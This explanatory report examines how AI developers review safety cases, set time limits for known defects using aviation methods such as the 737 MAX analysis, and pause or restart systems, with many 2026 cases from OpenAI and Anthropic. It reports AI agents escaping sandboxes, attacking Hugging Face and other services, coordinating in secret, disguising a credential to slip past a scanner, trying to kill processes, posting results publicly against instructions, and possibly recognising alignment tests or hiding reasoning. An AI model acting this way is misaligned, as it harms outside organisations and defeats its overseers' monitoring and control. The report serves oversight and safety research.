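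Individual vetoes make it much more likely that a doubt will stop the run. As an invented example, suppose four leaders each have a 70% chance of recognising a serious problem, independently of one another. If any one of them can veto the run, it would be stopped over 99% of the time, compared with only 65% if three of the four must object. But the leaders are hardly independent. They all read documents from the people who want to continue, so all four could miss a problem that the documents leave out. They also work for the same company under the same deadlines. An outside reviewer with access to the training logs would probably add more protection than a fifth executive.

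The guidelines cover training, not deployment, so they would not require OpenAI to re-review a coding agent already in use if somebody found a flaw in its sandbox. They also treat full safety cases only as an aspiration. Without one, the leaders can judge whether the documentation is reassuring, but they have no accepted argument to compare it with.

### What outside reviewers have found

A six-person team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Each member spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the team had no other contact with the company.

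The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to check the logic of each step, identify their own routes to severe harm and assess the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. The first was that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could in the tests. The second was that human oversight of an AI system differs too much from oversight of an employee. The third was that testing a product isn't enough without evidence that the organisation developed it safely.

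*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers lacked some of the most basic information. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to one research group or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

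The team graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because any probabilities would have been highly subjective. The tests moderately confirmed that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The evidence on situational awareness had the same weakness. The team judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. Those standards are harsh if the case was only a research exercise, but any developer that relies on a safety case to run a system should expect to meet them.

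METR grades the problems in a report rather than the evidence. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to overturn the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either of Anthropic's sabotage reports and agreed both times that the risk was low.

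METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

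METR's two larger objections on Opus 4.6 were that the model might have recognised the alignment tests and that the main evidence for limits on its abilities was a small staff survey. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain". METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of coding sessions from 10% to nearly all of them. After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

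METR was tougher on the February Risk Report. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on another staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR found the support inadequate even after taking Anthropic's planned changes into account. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* similarly described METR as questioning a Risk Report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

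METR accepted the February conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The right response is to amend the case so that it relies on the evidence that supports its conclusion. But some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release. It is also weak evidence about a more capable successor.

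### How a re-review goes wrong

A safety case's authors can influence a re-review even if they don't conduct it. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally said it could, including two who said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR was concerned that the follow-up had put pressure on them. A reviewer without a stake in the result should conduct such follow-ups, and should also question some of the people who gave the answer that suited the developer.

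AI reviewers can have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well find mistakes in the assessment, but its review should not count as independent, because the assessment is about Claude models. For important checks, METR recommends using several different AI models and having people verify their judgements.

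Reviewers may also narrow a question until they can answer it. For example, counting how often the coding agent's written reasoning visibly disagrees with its actions in 200 sessions is much easier than finding out whether the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. A count of zero is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out reasoning that looks consistent and is still misleading. The Arcadia reviewers found much the same gap between the tasks Google DeepMind had tested and the claim it wanted to make. To guard against this, the developer should write down the question before the review and put it next to the answer afterwards. Somebody has to openly accept any unanswered part as a residual doubt.

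Amending a safety case can also introduce new problems. Suppose the developer responds to the doubt about written reasoning with an amendment that has the monitor read the agent's actions too. This doubles the number of alerts, so a second amendment lets staff clear routine alerts in batches. A third gives the agent access to customer data on the basis of the monitor's original catch rate. Each amendment seemed reasonable to the people who approved it, but the third relies on a catch rate from before the second weakened the monitoring.

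Checking each repair separately is not enough. Someone who wrote none of the amendments should also read the whole safety case from the top claim down, for example after every five amendments or before the agent is allowed to do more. That person should compare it with the last version that reviewers accepted as a whole, and should be able to reopen doubts that earlier reviews dismissed.

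## How long a system may keep running with a known defect

Fixing a material gap can take weeks or months. Operators usually keep the system running under restrictions in the meantime, so somebody has to decide how long they may do so. Nuclear regulators agree these time limits in advance for particular equipment, through limiting conditions for operation. Aviation regulators have a formula that also covers defects nobody foresaw.

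### Aviation's risk allowance

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the formula in guidance known as GM 21.A.3B(d)(4). The target for large aeroplanes is at most one catastrophe in ten million flying hours from problems with the aircraft itself. The guidance assigns three quarters of that risk to the basic design and keeps a quarter for defects that emerge in service. It assumes ten such defects over an aircraft's life of 60,000 hours. Each defect therefore gets this allowance:

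1/10,000,000 per hour × 1/4 × 1/10 × 60,000 hours = 0.00015

An aircraft may thus run an extra risk of 1.5 in 10,000 while it waits for one repair. Dividing the allowance by the danger of the defect gives the time limit:

Hours allowed = 0.00015 ÷ estimated catastrophes per flying hour

| Estimated catastrophe rate per hour | Flying hours allowed | Calendar time at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
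| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| More than 2 in 1 million | None | Ground the aircraft |

Suppose engineers estimate that a faulty valve would cause a catastrophe once in five million hours, or 0.0000002 times per hour. Dividing 0.00015 by that rate gives a limit of 750 hours, which is three months of flying. If the valve were ten times as dangerous, the limit would be 75 hours, or about nine days.

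That second valve is right at the cut-off in the last row. Without a cut-off, the formula would allow an extremely dangerous aircraft to make a few more flights, which would hardly affect its lifetime risk but would be very unfair to the people on board. For large fleets, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the repairs must also not exceed 10%. At 1.5 in 10,000 per aircraft, a fleet reaches this cap at about 670 aircraft, so larger fleets need faster repairs.

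The limit is an average, so if mechanics work through a fleet at a steady pace, the last aircraft can wait about twice that long. But the operator can't lower the average risk by including aircraft it knows don't have the defect.

The operator first adopts every interim inspection, crew drill or route restriction that would help, and then estimates the remaining risk. EASA calls the resulting time limit a theoretical maximum, and says nobody should use it to delay a repair that could be made sooner without high expense or disruption.

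### The American method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate both the risk per flying hour and the total harm across the fleet. The agency published a draft of a new handbook for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

The draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through the example of an imaginary aircraft with a faulty capacitor in its entertainment system. The capacitor has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flying hours, and one of those times it burned through its case. Engineers guess that 1 in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrollable fire, and that 9 in 10 of those fires would cause a crash. About 0.5% of short circuits would therefore end in a crash (1/9 × 1/20 ×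 9/10), and such a crash would kill 68% of the people on board.

The risk of death is then about 3.5 in a billion per flying hour, far below the FAA's guideline of 1 in 10 million. But over the remaining 33 years of a fleet averaging 335 aircraft, the expected number of accidents, weighted by the share of occupants killed, is 0.03. This is above the guideline of 0.02, so the problem appears to need a mandatory fix. TARAM also calculates how many days the FAA has before the risk that builds up during the repair programme reaches a guideline.

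The fleet result depends heavily on the guess about fires. The draft's worksheet gives it as 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, presumably by mistake, which would make the fleet result 0.15. EASA asks for "reasonably cautious assumptions", whereas the FAA, in its draft, calls for the best estimate and warns against overestimating. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance gave no explicit instructions on how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions.

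### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push its nose down and relied on a single sensor. That sensor was faulty and sent wrong data, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

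On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews who saw certain symptoms to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the control surface on the tail moves without a command. The directive did not mention MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive. On 27 November a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

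The FAA completed its TARAM analysis on 3 December. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over the programme's life, according to FlightGlobal. It also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, as reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Even so, it projected as many as 15 further fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed the flaw. (In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the figure is "at least 15".)

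FAA staff prepared a form on the problem, dated 11 December 2018, for the agency's Corrective Action Review Board. On 10 March 2019, before Boeing's fix was in service, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later. The public learned of the analysis at a House hearing on 11 December 2019.

Judged by a method like EASA's, the FAA's projection of 15 crashes supported letting the aircraft fly until the flaw was fixed. The fix certainly had to be mandatory, since the projection was hundreds of times above the guideline in the FAA's current draft. But the projection covered several decades and thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each is about 5 in 100 million hours. At that rate, EASA's formula would allow nearly a year for a repair, and the fleet in service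 was small enough to stay under the 10% cap.

The inputs were the main problem. If the crash rate is proportional to the share of crews who fail to react in time, as it is when analysts multiply the probabilities together, the answer changes quickly:

| Crews who fail to react in time | Implied crashes per flying hour | Time allowed by EASA's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 5 in 100 million | About 11 months |
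| 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 million | About 5 weeks |
| 1 in 2 | 2.6 in 1 million | None |

There was good reason to doubt the 1 in 100. Two crews were known to have faced the failure by then. One had lost the aircraft, and the other, on the same aircraft a day earlier, had saved it with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Neither had the directive, so a failure rate of 1 in 2 was too pessimistic for crews who did. But Boeing had evidence about a trained crew too. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. (Its report is the work of the committee's Democratic staff and is harsh on both organisations, though the simulator test comes from Boeing's documents.)

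The directive was also a weak interim measure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive did not explain MCAS or require training on it, and that the symptoms pilots saw differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The FAA relied on the directive to make 99 crews in 100 succeed, apparently without testing whether it would.

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision by saying that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reports. An FAA spokesman also said that such analyses tend to overstate risk, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. With roughly 350 aircraft in service, the FAA's figures implied about a 1.5% chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March, the day the second crash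 happened. One crash can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it makes it unlikely that the FAA overstated the risk in this case.

The decision was poor as well, because the FAA let the safety of the whole fleet depend on the least certain input to its calculation. It could have repeated the calculation with a higher failure rate, tested ordinary crews in a simulator, or grounded the aircraft until it had done so. The method contributed because it produced a single number, and officials had to notice for themselves how sensitive that number was to the inputs.

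The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months, on conditions that went well beyond the original software fix. MCAS now had to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot could pull back. Airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before putting each aircraft back into service. Pilots received revised procedures and had to train in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new MAX as airworthy.

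### What an AI developer would need

To use a rule like EASA's, an AI developer needs a failure rate, an agreed allowance and a measure of exposure to replace flying hours.

Developers can already measure exposure by counting tasks, sessions or hours of agent activity. These counts are cruder than flying hours, because fixing a typo and running for a week with access to customer data might each count as one task. Developers should therefore at least keep separate counts for different levels of access.

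Developers have failure rates for frequent problems such as jailbreaks, but mostly not for rare disasters. If an agent completes a million tasks without escaping its sandbox, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the escape rate is below about 3 in a million. Developers could multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, much as the FAA does with burn-throughs and fires, but this brings back the problem that safeguards can fail together.

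There is no agreed allowance for AI systems. Aviation's target reflects decades of accident statistics and regulators' judgement about what the public will accept. The limit in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues is only an illustration. A developer could choose its own allowance, but it would then be deciding how much risk other people should bear for its product.

Suppose the company with the coding agent chooses one anyway. It accepts a total of 0.04 harmful events a year, reserves a quarter of that for defects and expects ten defects a year, which allows 0.001 harmful events per defect. These figures are invented. As before, the agent does a million tasks a year, each with an original risk of two in a hundred million.

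| Defect | Added risk per task | Tasks allowed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fails five times as often as the tests showed | 8 in 100 million | 12,500 | 4.5 days |
| The sandbox gives no protection | 2 in 100,000 | 50 | 26 minutes |
| A model that plans ahead evades both the monitor and the sandbox | 5 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 minutes |

The last two rows mean in practice that the company should stop the agent, or restrict it until the remaining risk is much lower. The first row is more useful, since 4.5 days may well be enough to repair a sandbox. But the company has to know which row applies, and it may not know that when it first discovers a defect.

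If the restriction relies on people, the company should test those people before relying on it. Staff who approve the agent's deletions have the same role as the pilots in the FAA's analysis. The company could mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many the staff reject. If they reject only half, the restriction only halves the risk from deletions.

### Shared failures and changing use

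Even with good inputs, the calculation would be less safe for AI than for aircraft, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the company can expect one failure every ten days, almost always on its own, and can learn from the first. If one trigger makes them all fail together, the company can expect 1,000 failures at once about every 27 years. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and EASA's formula would allow the same amount of time.

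The MAX was partly like this, since every aircraft had the flawed software. But a sensor had to fail on a particular aircraft before the software could cause a crash. With an AI model, the trigger may be a jailbreak that thousands of people can copy the day after somebody publishes it. EASA's cap for the whole fleet therefore suits AI models better than the allowance for each aircraft. An AI developer should treat all copies of a model as one system and limit the total chance that they cause a catastrophe before the repair is complete.

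EASA's formula also assumes that a defect is equally likely to cause a catastrophe in every hour of flying, which isn't true of parts that wear out. The slides *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* offer an alternative for such parts, using the example of engine equipment whose failure rate nearly quadruples each time its age doubles. An AI defect can get worse faster than that as attackers find out about it, or as a model in training learns to exploit it for reward, so a measured failure rate may be far too low within days.

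Use can grow just as quickly. A company can give its coding agent to five times as many staff in an afternoon, while an airline can't triple its flying hours overnight. With five times the use, the 4.5 days in the example would shrink to less than one. The developer should therefore set the limit in tasks and have software count them down. If the developer gives the agent access to something new, it needs to redo the calculation, because each task could then do more damage.

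Defects also arrive faster in AI systems than in aircraft. Aviation spreads ten defects over an aircraft's life, about 20 years at typical use, while an AI developer might find ten in a month. If each defect gets a full allowance, the company will exceed its yearly total without breaking the limit for any single defect. It should keep a running total of the allowance it has used, and once the yearly total is used up, it should not keep the system running with another known defect.

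## Pausing and restarting an AI system

A developer has to pause a system when a defect has not been fixed within its time limit, or is too dangerous to be given one. The developer usually has options short of switching everything off.

### What a developer can stop

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a set of such options for models that prove dangerous after release. A developer could restrict who uses a model, how often and for what purpose, limit its capabilities, or shut it down. The table below lists similar options in rough order of disruption, and adds options for internal use and training.

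| What the developer stops | A doubt it might suit | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the volume, through rate limits | The monitor is falling behind | Every use, but more slowly |
| One tool, such as internet access | Testers attacked an older version of the sandbox | Work that doesn't need the tool |
| One group of users | A team has connected the agent to customers' systems | Everyone else's work |
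| Internal use | Staff see the agent working around its restrictions | Customers' use, if its safety case doesn't share the flaw |
| External use | Somebody publishes a jailbreak that beats every safeguard | Internal use under tighter controls |
| Training | The model is learning to exploit its environment for reward | Use of existing models |

A less disruptive pause can sometimes give more protection. If the coding agent's safeguards fail together, it would cause an estimated fifty or so harmful events a year, and cutting its workload by 90% would still leave about five. If the danger is that the agent attacks outside systems, taking away its internet access would disrupt staff less and might remove the danger. The developer should pick the smallest pause that removes the exposure in doubt, and a bigger one if it can't tell where the exposure is.

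A sudden stop can also do damage, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a database. For ordinary doubts, the developer can let it finish the current step and hand over to a person. But a developer who suspects the agent of sabotaging the database should stop it at once.

*Deployment corrections* covered models that a developer serves through an interface it controls, mostly to outside users. Nearly all the pauses of 2026 came at an earlier stage, while a company was training or testing a model or its own staff were using it. OpenAI was less able to stop models at that stage. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, the company already had central tools for quickly shutting down the models that customers use, but it did not announce an equivalent for research until November.

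### What nobody can recall

O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded models with published weights from their framework because a developer largely can't enforce restrictions on them. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, train away its refusals and pass it on. The developer can stop hosting the model, warn people and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. A safety case for releasing weights can't rely on a later pause, so the developer has to settle any serious doubt before publication. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, but the developer doesn't control when it happens.

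A pause doesn't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which staff told a model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model got out of its sandbox and posted them to a public coding site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the idea and built on it. The post only revealed a better way to train a small language model, but if it had contained a customer's password, closing it would have been much too late to keep the password secret.

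An agent may also have started programs that keep running after the model stops, or copied credentials that still work. So after pausing it, staff need to search for whatever it left behind.

If a model helped to build its successor, pausing the older model does not undo that contribution. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before letting newly trained models that advance its capabilities help to develop more powerful ones. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the aim is to give researchers time to examine each model.

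### Rules that pause by default

When the evidence is unclear, somebody has to decide whether the system runs in the meantime. Under OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alternative is to let the activity continue until somebody proves there is a danger.

Suppose a developer gets 100 top-priority alerts, of which 10 are real, and staff have half an hour for each (the figures are invented):

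| After 30 minutes, staff have | Real violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the violation | 4 | 0 |
| Reached no conclusion | 6 | 20 |
| Shown that the alert is false | 0 | 70 |

If the developer waits for proof of danger, it stops four of the ten violations and lets six continue. If it pauses by default, it stops all ten, along with 20 harmless activities. Pausing by default is worthwhile if letting one violation continue does more harm than about three unnecessary pauses. The choice is easy for a test that can resume the next day but harder for a service that hospitals depend on, which is a good reason to arrange a fallback in advance.

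Pausing by default also makes the decision easier for staff, because it is much easier to check whether an alert is true than to predict whether the behaviour behind it will matter. Late on Saturday 27 June, on-call staff let OpenAI's evaluation continue while the agents were moving through the network. Under the 30-minute rule, they should have paused it, because they could not have shown that the alert was false.

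OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reverses the burden of proof. It requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches a Critical capability threshold", so a company with inconclusive test results could read it as permission to carry on without them. To its credit, OpenAI didn't read it that way in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

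The 30-minute rule depends on someone answering the alert, so the work should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges it. OpenAI now stops work without a human decision in at least one clear-cut case, when monitoring detects during training that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes Control Room, OpenAI's tool for stopping research work. Every research job gets an identifier. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and within 35 seconds the job stops receiving output from any model. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent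 permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down or somebody attacks it, models refuse all requests until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research in November, and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

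The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps take the full time, the job stops after a little over an hour, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that. The coding agent would complete about 115 tasks in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for the system. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops followed false alerts. Control Room cuts off only the model's output, so the job's other code may keep running.

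A research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the job registers that link when it requests its identifier. A developer with such a register could look up every job that relies on a doubtful safety case and pause them all together. Without a register, staff would have to work out which jobs were affected while those jobs were still running.

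### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Ground for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed | Internal use | Not published; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards did better on replayed sessions |
| Hugging Face incident | Agents attacked outside companies during a test | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks for the training, longer for some other work | Each piece of work met new security requirements |
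| Largest training run | The same incident, and signs of Astra's cyber abilities | One planned run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| September network escape | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, attack tests and training offline |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

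The long-horizon model could work by itself for very long periods, and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one session it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and told the user it was doing so. After pausing the model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time.

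OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems too lenient for one example, in which the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out. The replays were also an imperfect test, because the model doesn't always act the same way twice. Even so, this is one of the better restarts of the year, because OpenAI tested the new safeguards on the failures that had caused the pause and restored only limited access.

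OpenAI published this account on 20 July. According to its later technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on the same day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolation environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A pause rule could not have helped during the attack, because OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that test and so had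 no alert to act on.

The two cases seem connected. OpenAI had already seen a model break out of a sandbox and had added monitoring where that model was in use, but the July test ran without that monitoring. A developer that fixes a flaw in one place should check for it everywhere else before restarting any system.

OpenAI lifted its pause after the attack in stages. It had first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what other work could resume. Safety and alignment research moved to the new secure environments first, which makes sense because its results help to decide whether other work is safe to resume. On 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting. Ten days later OpenAI let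 its largest run go ahead, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause was much wider than the harm that prompted it. One model had exploited a configuration error and contacted a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped nearly all work with tools on its most capable models. But the scope of a pause should follow the doubt, and here the doubt was whether OpenAI's training environments were really cut off from the internet. Every run relied on that. (The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. That would be a reason to doubt how the models behave as well as how OpenAI contains them.)

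Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was simpler because the public did not have the model yet. Holding back a release costs money, but nobody loses a tool they rely on. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay within its authorised scope. A better sandbox wouldn't settle that doubt about the model's behaviour. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the earlier version may never need a restart.

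### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in late July, shortly before it disclosed that its own models had hacked real systems during testing. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses resemble OpenAI's after the Hugging Face attack. At both companies, people had assumed that a test could not affect the outside world.

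On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its model weights against theft and make its models behave more reliably. Smaller research projects continued. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay a precaution and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that it delayed the full internal deployment of one model to allow more testing and better monitoring.

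The least disruptive time to stop is probably before training starts, since no run is in progress and no users depend on the result. But Anthropic's condition for ending its delay is vague. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and outsiders can't check whether it is satisfied. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. Anthropic could have more usefully named a few attacks that the new defences must withstand before training begins.

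Each company decided on its pause alone, and competition gives each a reason to keep the next one short. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The complaint is self-interested but fair. A company under that pressure is more likely to restart too early than too late, so it should write down the conditions for restarting when it pauses, before its competitive disadvantage grows.

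### What a restart should require

A developer should resolve the doubt that led to a pause before restarting the system. If the developer pauses the coding agent because its written reasoning may not reflect its actions, two weeks without an incident don't resolve the doubt, since the agent wasn't running. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models has the same limitation, and it will help only if researchers use the time to look for something specific. When nobody can resolve the doubt, the developer has to change the system or the safety case so that the case no longer depends on the doubted claim.

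The developer also needs to test the safeguards against the model that will run behind them. OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to find a weakness in a sandbox that had stopped its predecessors, so a ten-minute test, or a test with an older model, would have missed it. Testers also need about 3,000 attempts without an escape to show with 95% confidence that a sandbox fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Those attempts should vary, because repeating the same failed attack adds little evidence.

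The system should then return in stages. Suppose the coding agent comes back for a week at 1% of its normal workload, or about 190 tasks. If the repair has failed and the agent causes visible trouble in 1 task in 100, staff have an 85% chance of seeing it that week. If the agent causes trouble in 1 task in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. A staged return therefore catches frequent failures well but is nearly useless for rare ones, which the developer has to find by deliberately attacking the system. Loosening the safeguards later should count as another stage. After its long-horizon model returned, OpenAI kept adjusting the new safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they could gradually undo the repair if nobody repeats the original tests.

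The people who want to restart a system shouldn't decide whether it restarts. For a small pause, a security team that isn't responsible for the project could decide. If the doubt threatens the top claim of the safety case, the developer's leaders also have too much at stake to decide. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outside assessor with the power to refuse a restart would be a stronger check.

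### OpenAI's October restart

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. The account meets the first requirement fairly well. The September escape raised doubts about containment, and OpenAI responded by moving training and evaluation into offline environments and setting teams of AI agents to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes passages in which the company says that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from.

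The original doubt was right, and the problem went well beyond one configuration error. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A developer that had only corrected the September error and waited two weeks would have restarted with all of these flaws unfixed.

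OpenAI's conclusion, as The Tribune quotes it, is only that the company did not find an easy way onto the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. There may still be routes that take some effort, or routes that the monitors would notice. The second kind is acceptable only if somebody stops the agent in time, and on 1 October OpenAI had not yet announced Control Room. Better containment also wouldn't solve the whole problem, because it wouldn't explain why a model in training looked for a way out.

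The account does best on testing against the right model, because OpenAI used its strongest models as attackers and gave them a lot of computing power. But a model willing to deceive its developers might find a way out and not report it, so people and other companies' models should do some of the attacking. Training also produces more capable models, so a test from September provides weaker evidence as the run goes on. OpenAI said in November that it repeats these attacks continuously, which is the right response.

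This restart looks less gradual than the one in August, when OpenAI cleared work piece by piece. OpenAI now gives a single date for resuming both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. An 11-day pause also leaves little time to restart in stages.

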